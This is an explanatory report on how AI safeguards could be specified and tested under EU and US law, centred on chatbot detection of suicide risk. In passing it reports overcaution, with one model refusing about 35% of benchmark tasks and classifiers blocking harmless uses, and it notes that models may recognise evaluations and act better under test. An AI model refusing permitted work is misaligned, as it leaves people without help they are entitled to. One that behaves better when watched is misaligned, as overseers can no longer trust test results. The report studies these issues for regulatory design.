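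The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the human oversight requirements. The person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. This stop control is itself a safeguard, unlike the off switch required by the distraction rules, which disables one.

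A tester can press the button and see whether the system halts safely. A tester can also check the article's only numerical requirement, which applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for police and border control.

The rest is more difficult. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the overseer to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A provider could nominally meet this requirement with a paragraph in the manual. It may not have to build anything in, because Article 14 lets it choose measures for the customer to carry out instead. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists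 to costly studies of whether the oversight works.

A checklist for a hiring system would confirm that a recruiter can reverse a rejection. A study could test whether recruiters catch mistakes by giving them 100 rejections, 20 of them wrong, and counting how many of the 20 they reverse. If they reverse only two, the oversight is failing even though recruiters are able to reverse rejections. Like the drowsiness trial, such a study would be hard to justify for every minor update.

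Article 15 does not specify a level of accuracy, but the provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, turns the article into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provider has documented accuracy, error rates and limits. A provider could answer yes to that question whether its system is right 60% or 99% of the time.

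Still, the declaration gives testers a figure to check. If a provider declares 95% and an authority measures 80% under the same conditions, the provider has a specific shortfall to explain. Customers can also use the declared figures to compare products. The drowsiness rules have the opposite gap, since they set a minimum without requiring published results. A stronger law would require both.

The requirement for robustness, meaning how well a system copes with errors and unusual or hostile inputs, is even less settled. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

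### Marks, notices and the deepfake ban

The notice required by Article 50 covers customer-service bots, assistants, AI companions and social-media bots, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency*. A tester can immediately see whether the notice appears. The part most open to dispute is the exception for cases where it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person that they are dealing with AI.

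The marking duty is only partly testable. A tester can generate a picture and check whether software detects the mark. But the European Commission says marks must also be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, and the Act gives no figure for any of these. For example, it does not specify how much cropping or compression a mark must survive.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code that fills some of this gap. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, have judged the code adequate for demonstrating compliance. Companies that follow it are still not legally presumed to comply. Companies that break the marking duty face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Addleshaw Goddard.

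The new ban in Article 5 is the closest thing in the AI Act to a mandatory lockout. It covers child sexual abuse material and realistic sexual or intimate depictions of identifiable people made without their consent. Companies may not sell a system designed to make either. They also may not sell a general image generator if such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The preamble lists refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, and abuse detection as examples of such safeguards.

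The provider must account for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to bypass the safeguards without significant technical changes. It must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. NHTSA similarly treated drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot as a defect in the product.

A system could pass or fail a test of this duty depending on which part of the text an authority relies on. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the preamble accepts measures that match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. If a tester repeatedly gets a prohibited image with ordinary prompts, the provider will struggle to defend itself under either wording. If only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the result could depend on how well competitors' safeguards work.

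Tying the duty to the state of the art helps because the standard rises as filters improve, without a new law. The distraction limit, by contrast, will stay at 3.5 seconds until the Commission changes it. But under a state-of-the-art duty, a company can't know in advance exactly when it has done enough.

Testers who got an AI product to generate child abuse material would have created illegal material, a legal problem that car inspectors don't face. The preamble therefore allows testing to check compliance with the ban, but only where national law provides a defence for it. An outside researcher would need to check that such a defence exists before starting.

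The ban excludes medical images, cartoonish pictures and clothing try-on apps that expose no intimate parts. It does not require companies to allow these uses, so a generator that refused every request involving a human body would comply. None of the duties in either table sets a numerical limit on false refusals, and the car rules set none on false alarms.

### Who verifies compliance

A car model needs type approval before sale, but providers of most high-risk AI systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Among the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor, called a notified body. AI in a product such as a medical device follows that product's own assessment procedure, and adding AI does not automatically require a notified body. The Act leaves AI in cars largely to vehicle law.

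A provider can also decide that its system is not high-risk, even though its use is listed, because it does not pose a significant risk. The provider must document this assessment and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. As with car software updates, the company that bears the cost of the rules is the first to judge whether they apply.

After release, national authorities supervise most systems. The Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and for systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, appoint independent auditors, and order a company to explain its system and give access to it. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover.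 These powers go well beyond reading a manufacturer's documents, but the Office needs enough specialists to use them.

The United States has no equivalent federal approval for AI products. Instead, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December, the White House announced dates for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

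| What each company is to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own model-safety team | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | End of January 2027 |

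An authority can check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but that reveals little about safety. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies must also hire them a month before the internal minimum standards are due. An auditor may therefore check a company against rules the company wrote, much as a technical service tests a drowsiness warning with the manufacturer's script, though the technical service at least answers to an authority that can refuse approval.

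The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Such access is a serious risk, but it differs from a chatbot failing to notice that a user is suicidal, so the audits may not cover the safeguards that ordinary users encounter.

Avani Desai, who runs the assurance firm Schellman, asked who would audit the auditors. Her Fortune commentary, *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), criticised the accord, and its headline called the audit terms a "giant loophole". Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the question is fair. The EU designates technical services for cars, whereas the announced dates come with no requirement for an official body to approve the auditors.

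### Reading conversations to protect people

EU law forbids the distraction warning system from identifying the driver and requires its data to stay in a closed loop inside the car. The system can work this way because it needs only a few seconds of gaze data and gives the same warning to whoever is in the seat, whereas an AI safeguard often needs more information.

To detect distress, software has to read what the user writes, and one message may not be enough. Someone who writes that they won't be around next year may be moving abroad or thinking of suicide, and only the earlier messages show which. A detector that deletes each message after checking it will be more private but make more mistakes. Most chatbots also run on the company's servers, so the conversation has already left the user's device before any safeguard checks it.

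The California statute's only privacy protection is a ban on including personal information in the annual reports. It does not limit how long an operator may keep a record that a user seemed suicidal, or how else the operator may use it. In the EU, the AI Act leaves general data-protection law in force. That law gives extra protection to health data, which would normally include a note that someone is suicidal.

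Lawmakers could still borrow much of the car rule. A chatbot could detect distress, show the hotline number, add one to an anonymous count and delete the record that it flagged the user. The company would need only the count for California's report. For age checks, having the user's device share only an age bracket reveals far less than giving the chatbot company a passport.

The deepfake ban is harder to reconcile with anonymity. Its preamble suggests that companies that control access to their systems could track and report misuse, as long as they comply with privacy law. A filter can block a request without knowing who sent it, but a company has to recognise a user to suspend them for repeated attempts. The distraction warning doesn't need to recognise the driver, because it imposes no penalty for repeatedly looking down.

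Strict deletion also makes a safeguard harder to check. An operator can count its referrals without keeping any conversations, but finding the users it missed requires examining conversations that led to no referral. The Digital Omnibus accepts a similar trade-off for bias by allowing companies to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they cannot otherwise detect or correct certain biases, provided that they secure the data, do not share them and delete them afterwards. A comparable exception for a small sample of conversations, with the users' consent, would let an auditor estimate how many people in crisis a chatbot misses, though those who consent may write differently from those who don't.

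## How a performance requirement for an AI safeguard could be written and tested

Neither California nor New York specifies what share of suicidal users a companion chatbot must detect. A regulator could set that share in a specification modelled on the driver-monitoring rules. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that some chatbots could already meet a pass mark of 90% for users who state their intentions plainly, but probably not for those who only hint at them.

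### A specification for one safeguard

A chatbot rule needs a scale of risk, just as the drowsiness rules rely on a scale of sleepiness. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, sorted 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people in crisis into four levels. They based the levels on the Columbia scale, which clinicians use to assess suicide risk, and matched each level to a clinical response.

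| Level | What the person expresses | What a clinician would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A mention of suicide without personal risk, such as worry about a friend | Make sure that help is available |
| Ideation | Hopelessness or a wish not to exist, but no plan | Talk directly, plan for safety and follow up |
| Behavior | Thoughts of a specific method, access to means, or urgency | Assess the person promptly and limit access to means |
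| Attempt | A recent or imminent attempt, or a goodbye | Treat it as an emergency |

A regulator could use these levels to write the following specification.

| Element | Requirement for the chatbot | Nearest equivalent in the EU car rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The conversation so far reaches Behavior or Attempt | A long look into the lap, or level 8 on the Karolinska scale |
| Reference judgement | At least two of three clinicians, working separately, choose one of those levels | The driver's own rating of sleepiness |
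| Response | Name a local crisis service, ask directly whether the user is safe and keep the conversation open | A light with a sound or vibration |
| Time allowed | The next reply | 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more |
| Declared limits | A list of unsupported languages and formats, shown to users; at most one extra reply | Up to 1.5 extra seconds in difficult conditions |
| Sample | 300 at-risk conversations in each of four groups, and 1,000 ordinary ones | At least ten participants for drowsiness, one driver for distraction |
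| Pass mark | At most 21 misses in each group and four false alarms | Average sensitivity above 40% for drowsiness, no failed points for distraction |

At the Ideation level, the chatbot may respond but does not have to, and the tester scores neither choice. The drowsiness rules likewise allow a warning at level 7 but don't require one. A Californian version would have to make a response mandatory from Ideation upwards, because the state's law covers any user who expresses suicidal thoughts.

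Part of the required response comes from VERA-MH, a scoring guide that Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Under the guide, a chatbot should give specific crisis resources and ask at least one clear question about the user's safety. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) argue in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, that cutting off a user in crisis may itself do harm, so the required response also keeps the conversation open. A tester can check each part of the response with a yes or a no.

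A shorter time limit makes the test harder. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), a model had an 85% chance of acknowledging the risk in its first reply if the user disclosed past self-injury, but only a 27% chance if the user disclosed past suicidal thoughts. The odds of an acknowledgement rose by 62% with roughly every two further turns. A longer limit would give the chatbot more evidence and probably reduce false alarms, but some users would close the chat before the response came.

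The pass mark allows for chance. A chatbot with a true detection rate of 90% would miss 30 of 300 at-risk conversations on average, and would have less than a 5% chance of missing 21 or fewer. One that detects 95% would pass about 95% of the time. The four groups are plain statements, indirect hints, conversations of more than 100 messages, and teenage users. They are scored separately so that a chatbot can't pass on a good average while failing one group, which the drowsiness rules allow. If a chatbot stays within the limit of four false alarms in 1,000, the tester can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 1%.

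A sample of 2,200 would be impractical with sleepy drivers, but tests of an AI safeguard can use software to simulate the user. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots.

This specification covers only part of the problem, just as the distraction rule leaves out repeated short glances. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who get worse over days or weeks through compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, even when no single reply is unsafe. A rule triggered by what a user writes in one conversation would miss many of them.

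### Whether clinicians agree on who is at risk

Clinicians' ratings can serve as a reference only if clinicians agree with each other. Studies have found anything from near-perfect agreement to very little. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) reported the lowest figures in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, after asking three psychiatrists to rate chatbot replies. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance, although the studies used different statistics.

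| Study | What the clinicians rated | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnan and colleagues | How serious the risk in a post was | 3 psychiatrists, 20 posts | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Bentley and colleagues | Whether a chatbot showed specific safe or unsafe behaviours | 3 clinicians for each of 90 simulated conversations | 0.77 |
| Jafari and colleagues | How safe and how good a reply was | 3 psychiatrists, 360 replies | 0.09 to 0.30 |

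Jafari and colleagues found that the psychiatrists disagreed most on suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that they had different clinical philosophies. One put safety first, for example, while another cared more about keeping the person engaged. Averaging their scores would produce a standard that none of them held.

Under the specification, clinicians judge only how serious the user's words are, which avoids some of this disagreement. The law defines the response, so clinicians don't have to agree on what makes a good reply. But the high agreement on seriousness was measured on only 20 posts, with a statistic that gives partial credit for near misses. Automated methods had the most difficulty with the boundary between Ideation and Behavior, where the specification sets its trigger. A regulator would need a larger study of this boundary before relying on it.

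Clinicians also can't rate every conversation each time a company changes its product, so software would have to do most of the scoring, and that software needs testing too. In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), an early automated judge gave the top rating 88% of the time, while clinicians reviewing the same 75 conversations gave it 46% of the time. The software's ratings would have made a company's chatbot look much safer than the clinicians' ratings would. Bentley and colleagues later measured agreement of 0.81 between a newer judge and the clinicians' majority view. Those clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind VERA-MH, so an authority should repeat the comparison with its own raters.

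### One million conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Neither figure is a share of conversations, so the example below assumes that 0.1% of conversations are at-risk, or 1,000 in a million. It also assumes a sensitivity of 90%.

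| False-alarm rate | Correct interventions | Missed conversations | Mistaken interventions | Share of interventions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 100 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 100 | 90% |

A chatbot at the specification's limit of 1% would therefore be wrong 11 times for every time it was right. Drunk-driving detectors have the same base-rate problem. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease and accepts some false positives to detect more real cases.

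The share of a safeguard's flags that are correct depends on how common risky conversations are where it is used. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, examined conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. In a random sample of 600, clinicians found six that involved suicide or self-harm. An automated judge flagged all six and wrongly flagged five of the other 594, so 55% of its flags were correct. On a general chatbot where only 0.1% of conversations are at risk, the same error rates would produce 1,000 correct flags and about 8,400 false ones per million conversations, so only 11% of flags would be correct.

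Whether such a result is acceptable depends on what the chatbot does next. The table uses invented figures for how many mistaken interventions society would accept for each correct one. For each figure, it gives the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and the number of ordinary conversations a tester would need to check, with no false alarms, to be 95% confident that the chatbot's rate is no higher.

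| Response | Mistakes accepted per correct intervention | Highest false-alarm rate | Conversations needed to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline message | 20 | 1.8% | About 170 |
| Blocked conversation | 1 | 0.09% | About 3,300 |
| Call to the authorities | 0.1 | 0.009% | About 33,000 |

A chatbot with a false-alarm rate of 1% would be acceptable if it only showed a helpline message, because the 9,990 people who received one by mistake could ignore it. The same rate would produce 11 times as many mistakes as the table allows if the chatbot blocked conversations, and more than 100 times as many if it called the police.

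The stronger responses can also do harm when the detection is correct. A blocked user may have nobody else to talk to at the time. Saltz and Leibowicz report that police intervention can be especially dangerous for minorities at higher risk of police violence, and that some people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear being hospitalized against their will. If users expected a chatbot to call the police, many would stop telling it the truth, and the safeguard's sensitivity would fall.

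Predicting who will die is also much harder than recognising distress. Saltz and Leibowicz quote an estimate by Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, that only three or four of every 100 people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. If the 900 correct detections were 900 people at that level of risk, the police would visit all 900, of whom about 30 would otherwise die in that period. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that referred self-harm cases to law enforcement. OpenAI gave users' privacy as its reason for not doing so.

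A law could instead reserve the strongest response for the most serious level, but current tools don't grade severity well enough. Krishnan and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text for harmful content. They measured its performance with F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of alerts that are correct and has a maximum of 1. The tool scored 0.86 at separating the top two levels from the bottom two, but only 0.40 across all four, because it put too many posts in the most severe level. A language model given a psychiatrist's definitions of the levels scored 0.56, but the same psychiatrist had labelled the posts, which probably favoured that approach.

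### What laboratories and outside testers measured

The published results come from very different tests. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* gives separate figures for single messages, longer conversations and conversations that had already gone wrong. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of conversation length more directly in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, by inserting the same kinds of statement at different points in long transcripts.

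| Tester | Design and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than 1,000 difficult self-harm and suicide conversations, graded by software | 91% complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5 |
| Anthropic | Invented single messages with clear risk, three models | 98.6% to 99.3% appropriate |
| Anthropic | Longer conversations, two newer models and one older | 86% and 78% appropriate; older model 56% |
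| Anthropic | Real conversations started by older models and continued by each model tested | 91% and 73% appropriate; older model 36% |
| Mock and colleagues | 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers, 18 chatbots, 22 safety criteria | 43.3% of criteria failed, or 24.9% when the chatbot was told the user's age and given safety instructions |
| Kalinich and colleagues | 400 statements, with or without suicidal thoughts, up to 200 turns into a transcript; 49 models and 8 clinicians | Models' F1 fell as conversations got longer; clinicians' stayed at 0.86 |
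| Stamatis and colleagues | Random sample of 600 real conversations on one app | Crisis resources given in all 6 at-risk conversations |

These percentages aren't directly comparable because OpenAI chose cases that were difficult for its models. A score of 91% on its test could reflect better performance than 98% on an easier test. A legal test would use the same conversations for every company's product.

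Longer conversations make the task harder. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with clear risk but in only 86% of longer conversations. Eight of the nine proprietary models that Kalinich and colleagues tested still did better than the clinicians after 200 turns. The content of the earlier conversation mattered more than its length, and repeating the instructions restored most of the lost performance in therapy transcripts.

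OpenAI reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that safe responses in long conversations involving suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%". Without the starting rate, this could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, so a certificate should give the absolute rate of safe responses.

The results for teenagers are the most worrying. When a simulated teenager gave only indirect signs of suicide risk, chatbots failed to respond properly in 52% of cases, and telling them the user's age made no difference. This figure overstates how often an individual conversation goes wrong, because the researchers ran each scenario in several versions and counted it as a failure if any version failed. The results also show that a user's behaviour can change the response, since chatbots that weren't told the user's age were about 12 percentage points more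 likely to diagnose a mental illness when the teenager kept pressing them.

The same researchers examined the reasoning nine chatbots produced before replying. When a chatbot detected the risk but did not plan everything the situation required, 58% of its replies failed, compared with 66% when it did not detect the risk. A law that tested only detection would therefore miss many of these failures. The specification requires the response itself, just as the distraction rule requires a beep.

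AI products can do well in safeguard tests. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) tested Claude using accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. Claude showed crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm and kept showing them when testers pushed back or changed the subject.

Laboratories publish less about how often their safeguards wrongly flag harmless conversations. Anthropic reported that its models refused between 0% and 0.075% of harmless requests on subjects such as suicide-prevention research. At the upper figure, a chatbot would refuse about 750 of the 999,000 ordinary conversations in the example. The real number would probably be lower, because most ordinary conversations don't involve such subjects. But the figure covers only the model's refusals. Anthropic's post gives no error rate for the separate classifier that triggers a helpline banner in Claude.

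False refusals are far more common where a company has chosen a wide safety margin. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, outside testers found that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in one benchmark, after flagging science questions as biology or cybersecurity. An older model took over those tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version acknowledges that its classifiers still block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution". The law would therefore have to set a separate limit on false alarms for each safeguard.

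The companies' accounts of age prediction give no error rates. Anthropic flags users who reveal that they are under 18 and was developing a classifier for subtler signs. OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it knows or predicts to be under 18. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of those rules with the protections already on, so the results don't show how often the system mistakes a teenager for an adult.

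The teenage tests suggest how much such mistakes would raise the failure rate. If age prediction recognised 90% of teenagers, and only they benefited from the age prompt, the average failure rate would be 0.9 × 24.9% + 0.1 × 43.3% = 26.7%. If it recognised only half of them, the rate would be 34.1%. A regulator should therefore test age prediction and the teenage safeguards together, starting from an account for which the chatbot has not been given the user's age.

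The results support different pass marks for different groups. Some models already seem to exceed 90% on plain statements, but requiring 90% for indirect hints would probably keep most chatbots off the market. A regulator that followed the European Commission's approach would start lower and set a date for raising the mark. The regulator should also publish each product's score.

### Open-ended conversations and hidden tests

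People don't always express distress in recognisable words. One Ash user invented a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and for how close they were to it. The app's safety classifier did not react to later messages that used only this code, which no test set could have included in advance.

A fixed public test also becomes less useful over time. Stamatis and colleagues ran two older tests on Ash and six general-purpose models, and every model scored close to 100%. On another test, the general-purpose models gave potentially harmful answers to between 18% and 52% of prompts. A regulator that relied on the older tests would have concluded that all the models were equally safe.

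The authority should therefore keep its test conversations secret and replace them regularly. Secrecy is hard because a company that runs its chatbot on its own servers can read the test as it happens. Simulated users help by varying the conversation. Mock and colleagues' simulator follows a clinician's outline but writes each message in response to the chatbot's last reply, so a company can't simply train its model on a fixed script. The simulated users also have to be realistic, but clinicians gave mixed ratings to the realism of those in the VERA-MH study, and no teenagers checked the ones in SAFE-Teen.

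Replacing the test makes scores harder to compare over time. OpenAI warns that results from its earlier system cards generally cannot be compared with the latest ones, because the tests and graders have changed. An authority could solve this by running both the new version of a chatbot and the previously approved one on the new test.

Hidden tests can give a fair estimate of how a chatbot handles the kinds of conversation its testers thought of. They can't guarantee a response to every wording, and lawmakers should not promise one. Researchers have found that determined users can get past the safeguards of many chatbots, so a good score with cooperative users is weak evidence of how well a safeguard works with users who are trying to avoid help.

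### Updates that change the safeguard

A carmaker might revise its gaze software a few times a year, while an AI company can change a chatbot's behaviour overnight. An update can improve one safeguard and weaken another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 System Card* compares GPT-5.1 Instant with the October 2025 version of the company's standard model. The score for conversations about self-harm intent rose from 0.893 to 0.909, but the score for other mental-health conversations fell from 0.944 to 0.883.

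Companies also change parts of their products other than the model. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it reported that the models handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. It largely fixed this by revising the system prompt, the instructions that its own app gives the model before each conversation. An approval of the model alone would not have covered the fix or any later change that undid it.

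The law should therefore require approval of the whole product and a new test after any change to the model, its system prompt or its safety classifiers. Software can run most of that test, so repeating it would be much less work than repeating a trial on sleepy drivers. Clinicians could check a sample of the results after major updates. A company that needs to fix a dangerous fault quickly could release the fix first and test it within a few days.

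Re-testing is good at catching large drops but can miss small ones. With 300 conversations in a group, a measured sensitivity of 95% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a fall to 93% could easily go unnoticed. Several such falls would add up, but comparing each update with the version the authority first approved, rather than with the previous version, would make a gradual decline easier to see.

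### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and then behave better during them than it does with real users. OpenAI lists awareness of being evaluated as a limitation of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra. This does not show that the model treats simulated users in distress differently from real ones, but a regulator can't rule that out by running more simulations.

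The best check is to examine real conversations after release. In the Ash audit, Stamatis and colleagues ran an automated judge four times on each of 20,000 conversations. Clinicians then read the conversations that the judge had flagged as risky but the app's own safety classifier had not. They found 80 missed cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In 77 of them, the chatbot had given crisis resources anyway. The other three involved self-injury without suicidal intent.

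This is reassuring about Ash, but less than it seems. The judge chose which conversations the clinicians saw, so the clinicians could not find cases that both the judge and the classifier had missed. The random sample of 600 addresses this, but it contained only six at-risk conversations, and detecting all six is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%.

Random checks would be even less efficient on a general chatbot. In the example of one million conversations, the 100 misses are among about 989,000 that the chatbot did not flag. A reviewer would have to read almost 10,000 of these, on average, to find one miss. An authority would therefore need a second, more sensitive detector to choose most of the conversations for review, and a random sample to check that detector. Reviewers would also read some of the most private things people write, so the law would have to limit who sees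 them and for how long.

Monitoring can reveal a large gap between test results and real use, whatever caused it. But this takes time, and the users in conversations the safeguard missed will already have gone without help.

### Models that anyone can alter

Some companies release models that anyone can download, modify and run. Saltz and Leibowicz describe how Meta supplies a separate safety model alongside its Llama models and lets developers decide whether to use it. Testing Llama as Meta releases it would reveal little about a companion app built on it without the safety model.

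The same problem arises when other companies build closed models into their products. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in Anthropic's app than when developers used the model without a system prompt. In the tests with simulated teenagers, adding one prompt reduced failures for every chatbot.

The deployer, the company that offers the finished chatbot to the public, should therefore have to pass the test. It chooses the system prompt and the safety classifiers, and it can show the helpline message. The law could still require the model's developer to supply a working safeguard, switched on by default, and to publish test results with it on. A small deployer that kept the default could then rely on the developer's results and run only a short test of its own. One that removed or changed the safeguard would need the full test.

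This would reach most people who use a chatbot through an app or website, provided that the authority can act against the company behind it. It would not reach someone who removes the safeguard and runs the altered model on their own computer, and that person may be the one the safeguard was meant to protect. A driver who tapes over the camera still has to bring the car in for inspection, but personal computers have no similar inspection.

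## How people respond to warnings and approval requests from AI

A driver monitor can pass a test by beeping, and a chatbot by showing a helpline number, but neither response protects a person who ignores it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that general reminders and warnings from AI products change behaviour very little, while specific ones can change it a lot. Approval requests are also a weak safeguard for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, for example by running commands on a computer. When Anthropic tested asking people to approve an agent's next action, they approved 86% of the dangerous commands they were shown.

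### Reminders that the user is talking to a machine

In the last week of July 2026, days before the EU's chatbot notice became compulsory, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether such a notice makes people harder to persuade. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy. Each participant saw one of three notices, chosen at random.

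| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label identifying the chatbot as an AI made no meaningful difference, although nearly 98% of the people who saw it remembered it afterwards. It probably failed because it gave them no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had been talking to an AI. Explaining what the chatbot was trying to do, however, halved its influence.

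Participants saw the notice in only one conversation, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect may fade as people get used to it. A notice about intent also depends on the company describing its intent honestly. Still, the result suggests that lawmakers should require notices to include facts users don't already know.

Reminding lonely users that a chatbot is not human may harm them. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper that makes this case, by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media. They cite studies showing that people form strong attachments to companion chatbots even though they know the chatbots are machines. Some people confide in a chatbot because it can't judge them or gossip about them. Telling an isolated person that their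 only source of support is not human could make them feel more alone, and the researchers fear that in extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

This argument draws on related research rather than a trial, so it doesn't show how often reminders cause distress. But it undermines the assumption behind the reminder laws in New York and California that users who remember they are talking to a machine will become less attached to it. Campos-Castillo's employer, Michigan State University (2026), reports that the two researchers want studies of how to phrase reminders and how reminders affect emotional dependence.

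They also ask when a chatbot should hold back a reminder. A timer runs the same way whether a user is planning a holiday or describing a bereavement, so the three-hour notice may arrive at a bad moment. A chatbot that postponed the notice during emotional conversations would have to detect them, and would sometimes make mistakes.

No published trial seems to have tested timed break reminders in chatbots. A company could run one by randomly assigning users to get a reminder every hour, every three hours or never, then comparing how long they talk to the chatbot and how lonely they feel a month later.

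### Warnings that an answer may be wrong

"ChatGPT can make mistakes" is probably the most familiar AI warning. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested it on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read advice attributed to ChatGPT that disagreed with their diagnoses. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

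The title claims more than the trial can show. The students rejected the advice about 85% of the time even without a warning, so a warning could not have lowered their trust much further. The estimate is also imprecise, since the results are compatible with the warning halving the odds of a change or more than doubling them. A warning might have more effect on people who believe most of what a chatbot tells them.

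Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found that a disclaimer made people better at telling when to follow AI advice on logic questions, but not on numerical estimates. They gave 400 people difficult logic questions and asked them to estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw good or bad advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again.

The other two designs, which highlighted uncertain words or hinted at an answer without stating it, did not improve this ability on either task. In general, the designs made people follow both bad and good advice less often. This matters because most of a good chatbot's answers are right. If 80 of 100 answers are correct and a warning makes users reject 10 of the 100 at random, they will, on average, avoid two errors and lose eight correct answers.

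More specific warnings seem to work better. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of the research, found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Citing sources helped people resist wrong answers, probably because it made checking easier. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail also helped people find its errors. Explanations could backfire by making people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong.

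### A warning tool that people liked

People can value a warning without acting on it. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser tool that uses a second AI model to check each chatbot reply and flag problems such as invented facts or flattery. For the first week, the tool recorded what 45 frequent users did but hid its flags. In the second week, users could see them.

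Afterwards, 44 of the 45 users agreed that the tool had made them more aware of possible harms, and users rated 67% of the visible warnings as helpful. Their behaviour changed much less. They questioned, checked or corrected the chatbot after 8.7% of hidden flags and 10.8% of visible ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Corrections and challenges rose from 2.4% to 6.2%, but requests for sources fell.

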